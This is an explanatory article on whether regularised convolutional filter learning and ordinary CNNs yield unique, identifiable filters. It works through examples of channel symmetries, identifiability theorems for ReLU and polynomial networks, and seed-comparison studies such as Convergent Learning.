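# Does regularised convolutional filter learning give unique, interpretable features?

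## What does it mean to say that a learned filter is unique?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a machine-learning model for signals and images. It slides filters, which are small lists or grids of numbers, along the input and records how strongly each stretch of the input matches each filter. The numbers in the filters are learned in training, which starts from random values, so two runs on the same data can end with different filters. It is then unclear how much of a filter's shape comes from the data and how much from the starting values. Convolutional transform learning (CTL), a family of methods that researchers in Delhi and Paris introduced in 2018, adds penalties to training that, according to its authors, make the learned filters unique. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "unique" means.

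### Filters, channels and training

Take the signal 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, 1 and the filter (−1, 0, 1). At each position, multiply the three signal values under the filter by the filter's three numbers and add up the results. The first window, 2, 2, 2, gives 0. The next, 2, 2, 5, gives −2 + 0 + 5 = 3. The whole output is 0, 3, 3, 0, −4, positive where the signal rises and negative where it falls, so the feature this filter responds to is a rise. (Convolution in the mathematician's sense flips the filter before sliding it. Most CNN software skips the flip, and nothing here depends on it.)

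A second filter, (1, 0, 1), turns the same signal into 4, 7, 7, 10, 6, a rough measure of its level. Each filter's output is a channel, and a filter in the next layer spans both channels, with three numbers for each. Between layers, most CNNs apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative values to zero. The rise channel becomes 0, 3, 3, 0, 0, losing the fall at the end. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single convolution with a longer filter.

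In practice, as *Learning CNN Filters via Generalized Stein's Method* (2026) notes, the training method is gradient descent, which computes how the error would change with each number in the filter, then moves every number a little in the direction that lowers the error. Suppose the filter is (0, 0, 1), the window is (2, 2, 5) and the desired output is 3. The actual output is 5, which is too high by 2. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the error times the window, 2 × (2, 2, 5) = (4, 4, 10). A step of 0.01 against the gradient moves the filter to (−0.04, −0.04, 0.9) and lowers the output to 4.34. Further steps bring the output to 3 and the filter to about (−0.12, −0.12, 0.70).

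But (−1, 0, 1) also gives exactly 3 on this window, and so does (0, −1, 1). A training run that started at either would never move, so with one window to fit, the starting point decides where training ends. If we add the window 2, 2, 2 with desired output 0 and the window 2, 5, 5 with desired output 3, then (−1, 0, 1) is the only filter that fits all three. A real CNN has far more data, but it also has many filters in several layers, and a change in one can compensate for a change in another, so more data alone does not guarantee a unique set of filters.

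### The claim and its wordings

CTL learns its filters from unlabelled data. Two terms in its loss depend only on the filters: a norm penalty on the sum of squared filter values, and a log-determinant penalty that grows without limit as any filter in a layer approaches a weighted sum of the others. In *DeConFuse*, Gupta, Maggu and colleagues (2020) built a multi-layer version to forecast stock prices. They wrote that the regularisation from these two terms "ensures that the learnt filters are unique", which a CNN does not guarantee. They gave no proof, and the journal version of *DeConFuse* (2020) repeats the sentence.

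In the first CTL paper, *Convolutional Transform learning*, Maggu, Chouzenoux and colleagues (2018) objected that in CNNs "there is no guarantee that the learned filters are mutually different". They argued that a CNN only starts its filters at random and then relies on training not converging to keep them different. Random starts matter because if two filters in a layer begin with the same three numbers, and the next layer gives both outputs the same weight, they receive the same gradient at every step and stay identical. They did not measure the effect of convergence, and compared their method with a CNN only on classification accuracy for photographs of faces. Their remedy was a penalty to "promote the diversity of the learned filters", which encourages the filters to differ but doesn't guarantee that they are unique.

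The wording varies in other papers. *ConFuse* (Gupta, Maggu and colleagues, 2020) describes the same penalties in nearly the same sentence as DeConFuse, except that there they promote "the diversity among the learnt filters". *Deep Convolutional Transform Learning* (Maggu, Majumdar and colleagues, 2020) gives the aim of CTL as filters that are "unique and near to orthogonal". *SuperDeConFuse* (Gupta, Majumdar and colleagues, 2020) uses a weaker verb, saying that the penalty "promotes unique filters", which is "not easy to guarantee in CNNs". The word "unique" describes the set of fused features in the DeConFuse paper ("a unique set of coupled features") but the features themselves in the SuperDeConFuse paper ("a set of unique coupled features"). The strongest claim comes later, in *DeConDFFuse* (Gupta, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023), which presents a system for predicting interactions between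 drugs that "learns unique and interpretable filters in contrast with CNNs". The abstract of *Convolutional Analysis Sparse Coding for Multimodal Image Super-Resolution*, on sharpening one kind of image with the help of another, also uses the phrase "unique filters" but doesn't mention interpretability.

Most of these passages make best sense if "unique" means only that no filter in a layer duplicates another. Descriptions of such penalties in other papers fit that reading. *Bilevel methods for image reconstruction* (2021), a review, says that the log-determinant term forces the filter matrix to have full rank (no filter is a weighted sum of the others) and that the norm penalty settles the filters' scale. It describes the purpose of several related penalties as filter diversity. *Convolutional Analysis Operator Learning* (2018), which presents a closely related method, justifies its diversity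 term by saying that without it "all filters could be identical".

However, Maggu and colleagues also made a much stronger claim in the 2018 paper. They wrote that the starting value of the filter matrix "plays no role in the learning process" because the training problem is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with no separate dips to get stuck in. If so, a CTL user could expect the same result from every random start. Two years later, Maggu and colleagues described the multi-layer problem as non-convex and promised convergence only to a local minimiser, a setting that no small change improves. This literature therefore uses one word for at least two different properties, and it helps to distinguish them before testing any of them.

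### Four meanings, with two filters

Pair P consists of the level filter (1, 0, 1) and the rise filter (−1, 0, 1), and pair Q consists of the filters (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The filters in Q just copy the left and the right value of each window.

Filters are distinct if they differ from one another within a single model. Both pairs meet this requirement, but a layer that holds (−1, 0, 1) twice does not. The requirement is weak, since (−1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 1.01) also meet it. The log-determinant penalty is somewhat stricter, because it is infinite when one filter is a multiple of another, as with (−1, 0, 1) and (−2, 0, 2). Maggu and colleagues seem to use "distinct" in this stricter way. They remark that when a layer has more filters than each filter has numbers, the surplus filters are linear combinations of the rest, and they do not count those as distinct. On either reading, the filters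 can be distinct within each trained model and still differ between models, as when one run ends at P and another at Q.

A unique minimiser is a property of the training objective: only one setting of the filters attains its lowest value. Let a model add the outputs of two filters a and b, with no ReLU, and let the data call for the combined filter c = (0, 0, 2). Pair P fits, because its two filters sum to (0, 0, 2). So does (0, 0, 2) together with (0, 0, 0), and so do infinitely many other splits. Now add a norm penalty, so that the cost is

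‖a + b − c‖² + 0.1(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²),

where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared numbers in a. Exactly one minimiser remains, and it is a = b = (0, 0, 0.95), to two decimals. The solution is unique in the strict mathematical sense, and the two filters are identical. This is the very duplication that the 2018 paper complained of, and here it is the result of training to full convergence.

That cost is convex, so gradient descent with small enough steps reaches its lowest value from any starting point. In a non-convex example, one filter is fixed at (1, 0, 1), the other is w times (−1, 0, 1), and the cost is (w² − 1)² + 0.1(1 + w). The lowest cost, about 0, occurs only at w ≈ −1.01, but the cost also has a local minimum of about 0.2 near w = 0.99. A run that starts at w = −0.5 reaches the lowest cost and produces a filter for falls, while one that starts at w = 0.5 stops at the local minimum and produces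 a filter for rises. The learned filter therefore depends on the random seed, which sets the starting values, even though the minimiser is unique.

Identifiability ties the filters to something outside the training run, either the function the model computes or an assumed process behind the data. Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos (2017), in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, give a formal version for a neighbouring problem, in which a data matrix X is the product of two unknown factors, X = WHᵀ. An analyst picks a criterion and looks for the factors that minimise it. The model is identifiable, under a stated condition on the true factors W and H, if every optimal solution has the form

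W⋆ = WΠD and H⋆ = HΠD⁻¹,

where Π reorders the columns and D rescales them. With P as the two columns of W, the answer (−2, 0, 2), (1, 0, 1) therefore counts as correct: it is P in the other order with one filter doubled. Q does not count. Fu and colleagues add that the same factorisation can be identifiable under one criterion and not under another, so a bare statement that some factors "are identifiable" is incomplete.

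Distinct filters can fail this test completely. Suppose a second layer, again with no ReLU in between, takes three times the first output of P plus the second. The combined filter is (2, 0, 4). Twice the first output of Q plus four times the second gives the same combined filter. On the window 2, 2, 5 both models output 24, and they agree on every other input. For any weights on P, there are weights on Q that produce the same function. The filters within each pair are at right angles and of equal length, yet no amount of input–output data could reveal which pair a model contains. A ReLU between the layers generally prevents this kind of mixing, but not every change of filters that leaves the function unchanged. *Learning CNN Filters via Generalized Stein's Method* targets only the column space of the first-layer filters, the set of all their weighted sums, which is the same for P and Q.

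Retraining may not recover the same filters either, even if they are identifiable. Fu and colleagues prove their theorem for optimal solutions, but they note that their criterion is nonconvex, so an algorithm may stop at a point that isn't optimal. Different runs may also learn slightly different functions. One function may need a rise filter and a level filter, while another needs a rise filter and a copy of the middle value, (0, 1, 0). The two sets of filters would then differ even if each function determined its own filters exactly.

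Learned filters are reproducible if training finds them again from another random start. If one run learns a set of filters P, a second run would normally count as reproducing it if it learned the same filters in a different order, but not if it learned a different set Q. Reproducibility is a property of the whole procedure, including the data, the algorithm and the stopping rule, and the direct check is to retrain on the same data and compare the filters. In the DeConFuse experiments, Gupta and colleagues instead drew random starting weights for each of 150 Indian stocks and reported forecasting errors. The mean absolute error on closing prices was 0.016, against 0.295 for the better of two competing networks. But each random start was paired with different data, so even comparing filters across stocks could not separate the effect of the seed from the effect of the stock. The low error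 doesn't show that the filters are reproducible either, because any set of filters that forecasts well would produce it.

Training can also reproduce the same filters when the function the model computes does not determine them. In the norm-penalty example, every run ends with both filters equal to (0, 0, 0.95), although other splits between the two filters would give the same function. The split is the same each time only because of the penalty.

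Uniqueness matters to people who interpret networks because they draw conclusions about the model, and sometimes the data, from its filters. Someone who finds P would report that the model measures level and rise, while someone who finds Q in a model that computes the same function would report that it copies the left and right values. Both reports describe the filters accurately. But if the other pair would have worked equally well, "this network detects rises" may describe an accident of training rather than something the task requires. Fu and colleagues call identifiability "entangled with interpretability" in applications such as topic mining, where an analyst hopes to treat each recovered factor as a real theme in a set of documents. Even so, data can fully determine a filter that means nothing to a human reader.

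## Why can two CNNs with different filters compute the same function?

Each layer of a CNN receives only the outputs of the layer before it, so if the later layer can undo a change to an earlier filter, the network computes the same function. This is why the pairs P and Q were interchangeable when there was no ReLU between the layers. With a ReLU, the filters in any ordinary network can still be reordered and rescaled, and a few other changes are possible when the filters are related in particular ways.

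### Order and scale

Suppose a ReLU follows each filter of P, the level filter (1, 0, 1) and the rise filter (−1, 0, 1). The output is again three times the level channel plus the rise channel, so the window 2, 2, 5 gives 3 × 7 + 3 = 24, as before. If we list the rise filter first and move the output weights along with the channels, the output is still 24. We can order c channels in c! = c × (c − 1) × … × 1 ways, which is about 3.86 × 10²¹⁵ for 128 channels. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) gives the rule for convolutional layers. A channel moves with all its positions, its outgoing weights and its bias, which is a learned number that the layer adds to the filter's output before the ReLU.

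A filter can be rescaled without changing the network's function if its outgoing weight is rescaled to compensate, because ReLU(3t) = 3 ReLU(t). Multiplying the rise filter by 3 gives (−3, 0, 3), which outputs 9 instead of 3 on the same window. Dividing the outgoing weight by 3 then returns the channel's contribution to 3. If the filter has a bias, that must triple too. Any positive factor works, but no negative one does. Multiplying the rise filter by −1 turns its 3 into −3, which the ReLU sets to zero, and no outgoing weight can turn that zero back into 3.

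Each channel has one scale that can vary continuously without changing the function the network computes. A first layer with 64 filters of size 3 × 3 on a colour image has 64 × (27 + 1) = 1,792 learned parameters, including biases, and scale accounts for 64 of these degrees of freedom.

Both freedoms depend on the architecture. The scale freedom needs a suitable activation, the function applied between layers (here ReLU). ReLU6, for example, stops rising at 6, so a tripled filter reaches that limit at a third of the old input and the next layer cannot compensate. With the S-shaped activation tanh, a filter's sign can be flipped instead, since tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). In a residual network, a shortcut adds a block's input to its output. Deng and colleagues explain that the channels at the two ends of the block must therefore share one order and one scale, and only the channels inside it can change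 independently.

Rescaling or reordering filters makes them little harder to interpret. The filter (−3, 0, 3) responds to the same rises in the input as (−1, 0, 1), and a filter's place in the list has no meaning. The size of a filter's values can still mislead, though, because a filter with tiny values may have large outgoing weights.

Nor do the data settle the size. In gradient flow, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, each channel keeps a fixed difference between the sum of its squared incoming weights and the sum of its squared outgoing weights. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) finds conserved quantities of this kind for ReLU blocks with several convolutional channels and proves that there are no others. For illustration, let the filter be s × (−1, 0, 1) and its outgoing weight v, let training change only s and v, and let the data require sv = 3. Then 2s²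 − v² never changes. A run that starts at s = 1, v = 1 ends near s = 1.54, v = 1.94, while one that starts at s = 1, v = 2 ends near s = 1.30, v = 2.31. The two runs learn the same function and the same shape of filter, but each keeps a trace of its starting values in the scale. (Weight decay removes this freedom, as a later section explains.)

### Layers with no ReLU between them

Let a network have one channel, two layers and no activation. The first filter is (1, 1) and the second is (1, 2). On a window a, b, c the first layer gives a + b and b + c, and the second gives

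(a + b) + 2(b + c) = a + 3b + 2c.

The combined filter is (1, 3, 2), so inputs a, b and c give a + 3b + 2c. If the two filters are swapped, with (1, 2) first and (1, 1) second, the first layer gives a + 2b and b + 2c, and the second layer adds these to give a + 3b + 2c again. One network starts by adding neighbours with equal weight and the other starts by giving the right-hand value twice the weight, but both produce the same output for every input.

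Composing linear convolutions amounts to multiplying polynomials, as Graziani (2026) notes in *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks*. The filter (1, 3, 2) corresponds to 1 + 3x + 2x², which factors as (1 + x)(1 + 2x), so applying (1, 1) and then (1, 2) gives the same result as applying them in the opposite order. One filter can also be multiplied by any nonzero number, including a negative one, if the other is divided by it. For example, (−1, −1) followed by (−1, −2) also gives (1, 3, 2).

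Longer filters allow more than a swap of layers. The combined filter (1, 6, 11, 6) corresponds to (1 + x)(1 + 2x)(1 + 3x). If the first layer has filters of length three and the second has filters of length two, we can assign any of the three factors to the second layer:

| First filter | Second filter | Combined filter |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 2) | (1, 3) | (1, 6, 11, 6) |
| (1, 4, 3) | (1, 2) | (1, 6, 11, 6) |
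| (1, 5, 6) | (1, 1) | (1, 6, 11, 6) |

These are three different first-layer filters, even after we allow for scale. There are only finitely many such choices, and fewer still for images. A polynomial in one variable always splits into factors of degree one or two, which we can regroup, but a typical polynomial in two variables does not split. For example, the 2 × 2 filter with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) is not a product of smaller filters. *The Riemannian Geometry Associated to Gradient Flows of Linear Convolutional Networks* (2025) shows that for signals of two or more dimensions, almost every combined filter has a single factorisation into layer filters, up to scale and sometimes the order of the layers. Layers can be swapped only if their filters have the same shape and act at the same spacing.

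All of this concerns one channel per layer. With several channels and no activation the freedom is much larger, as P and Q showed.

### Opposite filters

A ReLU does not always remove the freedom of linear layers. For every number t,

ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t.

For any number t, ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. If t is 5, the left side is 5 − 0, and if t is −5, it is 0 − 5. So a filter and its negative, with outgoing weights 1 and −1, together pass a linear signal through the layer as if the ReLU were not there.

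Suppose one CNN has four filters of length two, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), where the first filter of each opposite pair has weight 1 and the second has weight −1. Its output is the sum of the two values in the window, so the window 3, 5 gives 3 + 5 = 8. A second CNN has the filters (2, 1), (−2, −1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0) with the same weights. On the same window, its first pair contributes 2 × 3 + 5 = 11 and its second contributes −3, so the output is again 8. The two networks agree on every window because (1, 0) + (0, 1) and (2, 1) + (−1, 0) both equal (1, 1). Any other pair of filters that sums to (1, 1) gives the same function, so there is a continuous family of such networks. Reordering and rescaling the filters cannot turn the first network into the second, since no filter in the first is a multiple of (2, 1).

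One might object that this network is wasteful, as the single pair (1, 1) and (−1, −1) does the same job with half the channels. But the identity also causes trouble in networks that contain no opposite pair. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, give an example with three filters that add up to zero, where reversing the sign of all three leaves the function unchanged. The same construction works with filters that are easy to read. Let a network add up the ReLU outputs of

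(−1, 1, 0), (0, −1, 1) and (1, 0, −1).

One network's three filters detect a rise from left to middle, a rise from middle to right, and a rise from right back round to left. On the window 1, 4, 2 they give 3, 0 and 0, so the output is 3. The other network uses the negatives of these filters, which detect falls. On the same window they give 0, 2 and 1, which also add up to 3. The outputs match on every window because the total rise equals the total fall when you go once round the three values and back to the start. The two networks therefore compute the same function, although an analyst would call one a rise detector and the other a fall detector.

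Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proves that for networks with one hidden layer, the only redundancy beyond a list of immediate equivalences comes from the identity ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. According to an earlier lemma, under certain conditions only the order and scale of the units can change without changing the function. Ramakrishnan gives a three-unit network that meets those conditions and shows that reversing the signs of its filters and adjusting one constant also preserves its function.

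Ramakrishnan shows that the networks with only order and scale free are dense, so an arbitrarily small change to the weights can turn any of these cases into one. For example, if the third filter above becomes (1, 0, −0.99), the three filters no longer add up to zero. On the window 2, 2, 5, the network then gives 3, while the version with its filters' signs reversed gives 2.95. The function now determines the signs, but detecting this requires measuring the output to within a few hundredths. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues distinguish identifiability from a stronger property, inverse stability, which requires that networks with nearly the same function also have nearly the same weights, up to order and scale. They report that inverse stability fails in general when the closeness of two functions is measured by their largest difference in output.

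### When the function does determine the filters

The positive results mostly concern fully connected networks, in which every unit has its own weight for every unit in the layer before. Their proofs use the fact that a ReLU network's function is piecewise linear and bends where a unit switches on or off. For example, a filter (−1, 0, 1) with bias −1 makes the function bend at windows whose right value exceeds the left by exactly 1. The position of the bend determines the filter and bias up to a common factor, and its sharpness determines the product of the filter's scale and the unit's outgoing weight. The bend doesn't determine on which side the unit is active, because (1, 0, −1) with bias 1 bends the function at the same windows. Swapping one filter and bias for the other changes the function only by a linear term. This change is usually visible, but linear terms from other units can cancel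 it.

Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, turn this into an exact criterion for one hidden layer. They call two units twins if the weights and bias of one are a positive or negative multiple of the other's. They call a network irreducible if the products of incoming and outgoing weights do not sum to zero over any group of hidden units. A network's outputs on some bounded set of inputs determine it up to reordering and positive rescaling of its hidden units exactly when it is irreducible and has no twins. The four-filter example fails because it contains twins. The three rise detectors contain none, but with outgoing weights of 1 their filters sum to zero, so that network is not irreducible.

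The words "bounded set" matter because pixel values and most measurements are bounded. Let t be the right value of a window minus the left. A rise filter and a fall filter with equal outgoing weights compute ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) = |t|, the size of the change. Stock and Gribonval show that the values of this function on all inputs determine the network, although its two units are twins. But if t always lies between −10 and 10, 2 ReLU(t) + ReLU(10 − t) − 10 computes the same function. For example, t = 3 gives 6 + 7 − 10 = 3, and t = −4 gives 0 + 14 − 10 = 4. The filters keep their shapes, but the fall filter is now always active and no longer detects anything. The two networks give different outputs only for inputs outside the range, such as t = 20.

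Depth makes matters harder. Stock and Gribonval exhibit a network with two hidden layers and no twins whose weights can still change continuously, beyond scale, without changing the function. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give sufficient conditions for any depth, and prove their theorem by recovering the first layer from its bends, then the next, and so on. The main conditions are:

- The rows of each hidden layer's weight matrix, one row per unit, are linearly independent, so no layer can have more units than the one before it.
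- The inputs reach the switching point of every unit.
- The later layers do not ignore a unit at the places where it switches.
- The bends produced by later layers never line up into a complete flat boundary that could pass for a first-layer unit.

If two networks of the same size both meet these conditions and agree on the given inputs, they are the same up to order and positive scale. An example from the paper shows why the inputs must reach the switching points. The function ReLU(x + a) − a equals x whenever x is at least 1, for any positive a, so a cannot be determined from inputs of 1 or more. The set of inputs must also have an interior, which no finite training set has.

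A CNN is a fully connected network in which many weights are zero and many others are equal, so these theorems could apply to it. If the function determines a network among all fully connected networks, it also determines it among the convolutional ones. But the first condition rules out most practical CNNs. For example, a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and a first layer with 64 channels of the same height and width has 65,536 outputs. The layer's weight matrix therefore has 65,536 rows of length 3,072, which cannot be linearly independent. The theorems don't apply to such a network, though its function could still determine its filters.

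*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) drops the restriction on widths for fully connected networks. It proves that every architecture with at least two units in its input layer and each hidden layer has an open region of weight settings that the function determines up to the order and scale of the units. Small enough changes to the weights stay inside an open region, so random weights have some chance of landing in it. The "most" in the title refers to architectures, not to weight settings. The paper also constructs an open region where a continuous family of settings computes the same function, even though no unit could be removed. A deep ReLU network can therefore be identifiable at some weight settings and not at others, and it can fail to be identifiable even without spare units.

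### One channel and a polynomial activation

The strongest positive result for CNNs covers networks with a single channel in every layer, no biases, and a polynomial in place of the ReLU. *Learning on a Razor's Edge* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn, 2025) proves that, for almost every polynomial of sufficiently high degree that is zero at zero, almost every function such a CNN can compute comes from exactly one setting of the filters, including their scale.

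With one channel, there are no channels to reorder, and the activation prevents factors from being traded between layers as they can be in linear networks. A polynomial activation with terms of different degrees also fixes the scale of the filters. Suppose the activation is t² + t³, and we multiply the first of two filters by λ and the second by μ. This multiplies the t² part of the output by μλ² and the t³ part by μλ³. The function stays the same only if both factors equal 1, so λ = μ = 1. A ReLU requires only that μλ = 1 for positive λ, so λ can take any positive value.

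The proof extends this idea to deeper networks by choosing an activation whose exponents lie far apart, such as 2, 5 and 26 for three layers. Each exponent gives one equation for the possible rescalings, and together the equations rule out every small one. Shahverdi and colleagues then show that no other setting computes the same function as the one with every filter equal to (1, 1, …, 1), and they use algebraic geometry to extend this result to almost all settings and almost all polynomials of the same degree.

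One simple exception to "almost every" comes from filters with zeros at the edge. Suppose the first layer's filter has length three and stride two, and the second layer's filter has length two. Then (0, 0, c) followed by (d, 0) multiplies the third input value by cd, and so does (c, 0, 0) followed by (0, d). The nonzero weight moves left in the first filter and right in the second to compensate. This can also happen with a ReLU between the layers. At stride one, the rise filters (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1) are interchangeable if the next layer's filter is (0, 1) after the former and (1, 0) after the latter.

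The theorem cannot extend to ordinary CNNs as it stands, because swapping two channels leaves the function unchanged, as does multiplying a filter before a ReLU by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weight by the same factor. Shahverdi and colleagues leave non-polynomial activations to future work and suggest approximating them by polynomials. This would not make ReLU filters unique in practice, because a polynomial that closely matches a ReLU over the range of the data also nearly shares its property that ReLU(3t) = 3 ReLU(t). Tripling a filter and dividing its outgoing weight by 3 would then change the function by an amount too small to notice, even though the two networks are different under the theorem.

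### Many channels

With several units per layer, a polynomial activation can at best make the weights unique up to the order of the units. Shahverdi and colleagues prove that almost every function a fully connected network can compute comes from finitely many weight settings, but they do not show that these settings differ only in order. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves uniqueness up to order for networks with one hidden layer and for those with one unit in each hidden layer, excluding networks that reduce to smaller ones. Its proof for other deep networks depends on a conjecture that it does not prove.

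Special functions can still be computed in several quite different ways. Graziani gives an example with two inputs x and y, two hidden layers of two units each, and squaring as the activation. The network computes (x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)². In one version, the first-layer weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which copy the inputs. Squaring gives x² and y², and the second layer takes their sum and difference and squares both. In another version, the first-layer weights are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which give the sum and difference of the inputs. After these are squared, the second layer takes half their sum, x² + y², and half their difference, 2xy, and squares both. The last layer then subtracts (2xy)² from (x² + y²)² to get (x² − y²)². For x = 3 and y = 5, the first version gives 34² = 1,156 and 16² = 256, and the second gives 1,156 and 1,156 − 30² = 256. Neither version has an idle or duplicate unit.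 Graziani counts three versions in all, and the third needs complex numbers.

Deng and colleagues have the most general result so far for ReLU networks with many convolutional channels. They consider rules that change the weights without changing the function. Each rule must work for every setting of the weights and be smooth enough that its behaviour near one point determines it everywhere. For fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with at least two channels in every hidden layer, they prove that every such rule only reorders channels and rescales them by positive factors. This doesn't contradict the example of the rise and fall detectors, because reversing three filters preserves the function only if those particular filters cancel, and a rule for every setting can't rely on that.

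Deng and colleagues also show that scale is the only freedom that lowers the number of dimensions in the set of functions these networks compute. With S learned numbers and H channels that can change scale independently, the set has S − H dimensions. Continuous families like the one built from opposite pairs therefore cannot occur at every setting of the weights, but the result does not show how common they are. Deng and colleagues call an architecture generically identifiable if, for almost all settings, the function determines the weights up to order and scale. They prove this property for fully connected networks with one hidden layer and leave open which deep architectures have it.

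Whether CNN filters are identifiable therefore depends on the architecture. They are identifiable for almost all functions of the single-channel polynomial CNNs, but not for any CNN with interchangeable channels if reordering them counts as a difference. Gupta and colleagues were therefore right that a CNN does not guarantee unique filters, but swapping two channels is enough to prove it. Someone interpreting the filters would care about differences that remain after matching for order and scale. Such differences are possible at some parameter settings of a deep ReLU CNN, but no theorem yet establishes whether training tends to end at one of them.

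## Do CNNs trained from different random starts learn the same filters?

CNNs trained from different random starts learn partly the same filters. In ordinary CNNs, most first-layer filters in one network have a rough counterpart in the other, but many filters in the middle layers have none. Some newer CNNs seem to use the same few filter shapes in every layer.

Exact symmetries cannot settle this question, because they relate networks that compute the same function, and two training runs usually end at different functions. In *RandomOut*, Cohen, Lo and Ding (2016) repeatedly trained a version of the image classifier Inception-V3, changing only the random seed. About 26% of the runs ended no better than chance, so those networks computed different functions from the successful ones. Networks with equal accuracy can also compute different functions. For example, two classifiers that are each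 right on 59% of images would disagree on 82% of images if they never made a mistake on the same one.

Two runs could therefore differ by more than the symmetries allow, or by less if training tends to produce certain filters. The only way to find out is to compare trained networks.

### Matching filters between networks

The order of filters in a layer is arbitrary, so the seventh filter of one network need not correspond to the seventh of another. Researchers can compare first-layer weights directly because both networks receive the same pixels. In later layers, the weights apply to the channels of the layer below, which may differ between the networks, so researchers usually run both networks on the same images and compare the filters' outputs.

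The usual measure of similarity between two filters' outputs is the Pearson correlation, which ignores scale. It is 1 if one output is always a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, and 0 if there is no linear relation.

The next step is to pair the filters up. Suppose network A has two filters for rises and one for level, network B has one for rises and two for level, and the correlations are:

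| | B: rise | B: level 1 | B: level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: rise 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A: rise 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A: level | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Semi-matching pairs each filter in A with the filter in B it correlates with most, and several filters in A may share a partner. The average correlation here is 0.93. One-to-one matching uses every filter once and maximises the total correlation. It has to pair one of A's rise filters with a level filter in B, so the average falls to 0.67, although both networks contain the same two features and differ only in the number of copies.

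Semi-matching has the opposite weakness, as Khosla and Williams (2023) show in *Soft Matching Distance*. A wide layer has so many candidate matches that it tends to score as similar to any other layer. In their example, two networks of three units each score 0 against each other, but both score 1 against a third network with six units. They propose soft matching, which can split a unit's weight among several partners but must give every unit in a network the same total weight. If the six units are copies of the units in the two small networks and are unrelated to one another, each small network scores only 0.5 against the large one.

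Other popular measures compare whole layers and ignore rotations, so they can miss differences between individual filters. In the earlier example, pair P has filters for level and rise, and pair Q has filters that copy the left and right values. Without a ReLU, the outputs of P are those of Q rotated by 45 degrees and multiplied by √2, so a rotation-invariant measure gives the two layers the same score as identical layers. One-to-one matching does show a difference, because each filter in P has a correlation of only 0.71 with its partner in Q if the left and right values vary independently and by the same amount. An analyst would still describe the matched filters differently, so even a correlation of 0.7 doesn't establish that two filters detect the same thing.

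### Four networks trained on ImageNet

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four networks from different random starts on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. Each network closely followed AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) and three fully connected ones. Their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. The researchers then correlated the filters' outputs over the whole validation set and every position in the images, comparing only filters in the same layer.

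In conv1, correlations for semi-matches between the first two networks ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. Most filters, especially the well-matched ones, had the same partner under one-to-one matching as under semi-matching. Average agreement was highest in conv1 and lowest in conv4.

A filter with no good partner might still correspond to a combination of several filters in the other network. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a mapping that predicts each channel of one network as a weighted sum of the other's channels. They added a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero if it is strong enough, and measured the squared prediction error:

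| Layer | Filters | Share with no match above 0.5 | Error with no penalty | Error with the heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.517 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.514 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.496 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.488 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.477 |

The correlation threshold of 0.5 is lenient, since at that level one output accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other. Even so, about 350 of the 384 filters in conv4 had no partner that met it.

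The heaviest penalty probably leaves almost all the weights at zero, so the last column is roughly the error of predicting nothing. Compared with that error, the mapping works well in conv1 and moderately well in conv2. It also needs few filters. In conv1, a mapping that used an average of 4.7 filters per prediction had an error of 0.235, and in conv2 an average of 2.5 filters did nearly as well as using all of them. If the corresponding layers of the two networks had differed by an arbitrary rotation, each prediction would have needed most of the filters.

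Li and colleagues concluded that small groups of filters in the two networks span the same subspace (the same set of weighted sums) although the individual filters differ, as with P and Q. The groups can differ in size. In one case, four filters in the first network and three in the second responded to green objects, so one-to-one matching would have left one of the four without a partner, as in the example with the rise filters.

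The results for conv3 to conv5 are harder to interpret, because the mapping did poorly there even with no penalty. The filters may have had no counterparts, or the mapping may have missed them. In conv4, a light penalty lowered the error from 0.478 to 0.423, even though a mapping with no penalty could have used the same weights. Li and colleagues said they did not fully understand these failures and left the three layers out of their further analysis of the mapping.

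Correlation could also miss nonlinear relations, so they repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much information one output gives about another, whether or not their relation is linear. Seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 stayed the same, so the choice of measure does not seem to explain the mismatches.

The networks also differed in how strongly similar filters responded. A conv2 filter for horizontal lines had an average output of 121.8 in the first network, while similar filters in two others averaged about 27. Correlation is unaffected by this difference, which is appropriate for an analyst who cares about what a filter detects. But two filters with a correlation near 1 can still have different weights.

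### New seed or new examples?

*Convergent Learning* kept the training data fixed and changed the starting values. Cohen and colleagues also did the reverse, which helps to separate the two effects. Their small network, CraterCNN, classified 15 × 15 pixel images of the surface of Mars as showing a crater or not. It had two convolutional layers of 4 × 4 filters and one fully connected layer. The network learned almost identical filters when they changed the training examples but kept the seed, and "drastically different" filters when they changed the seed but kept the examples.

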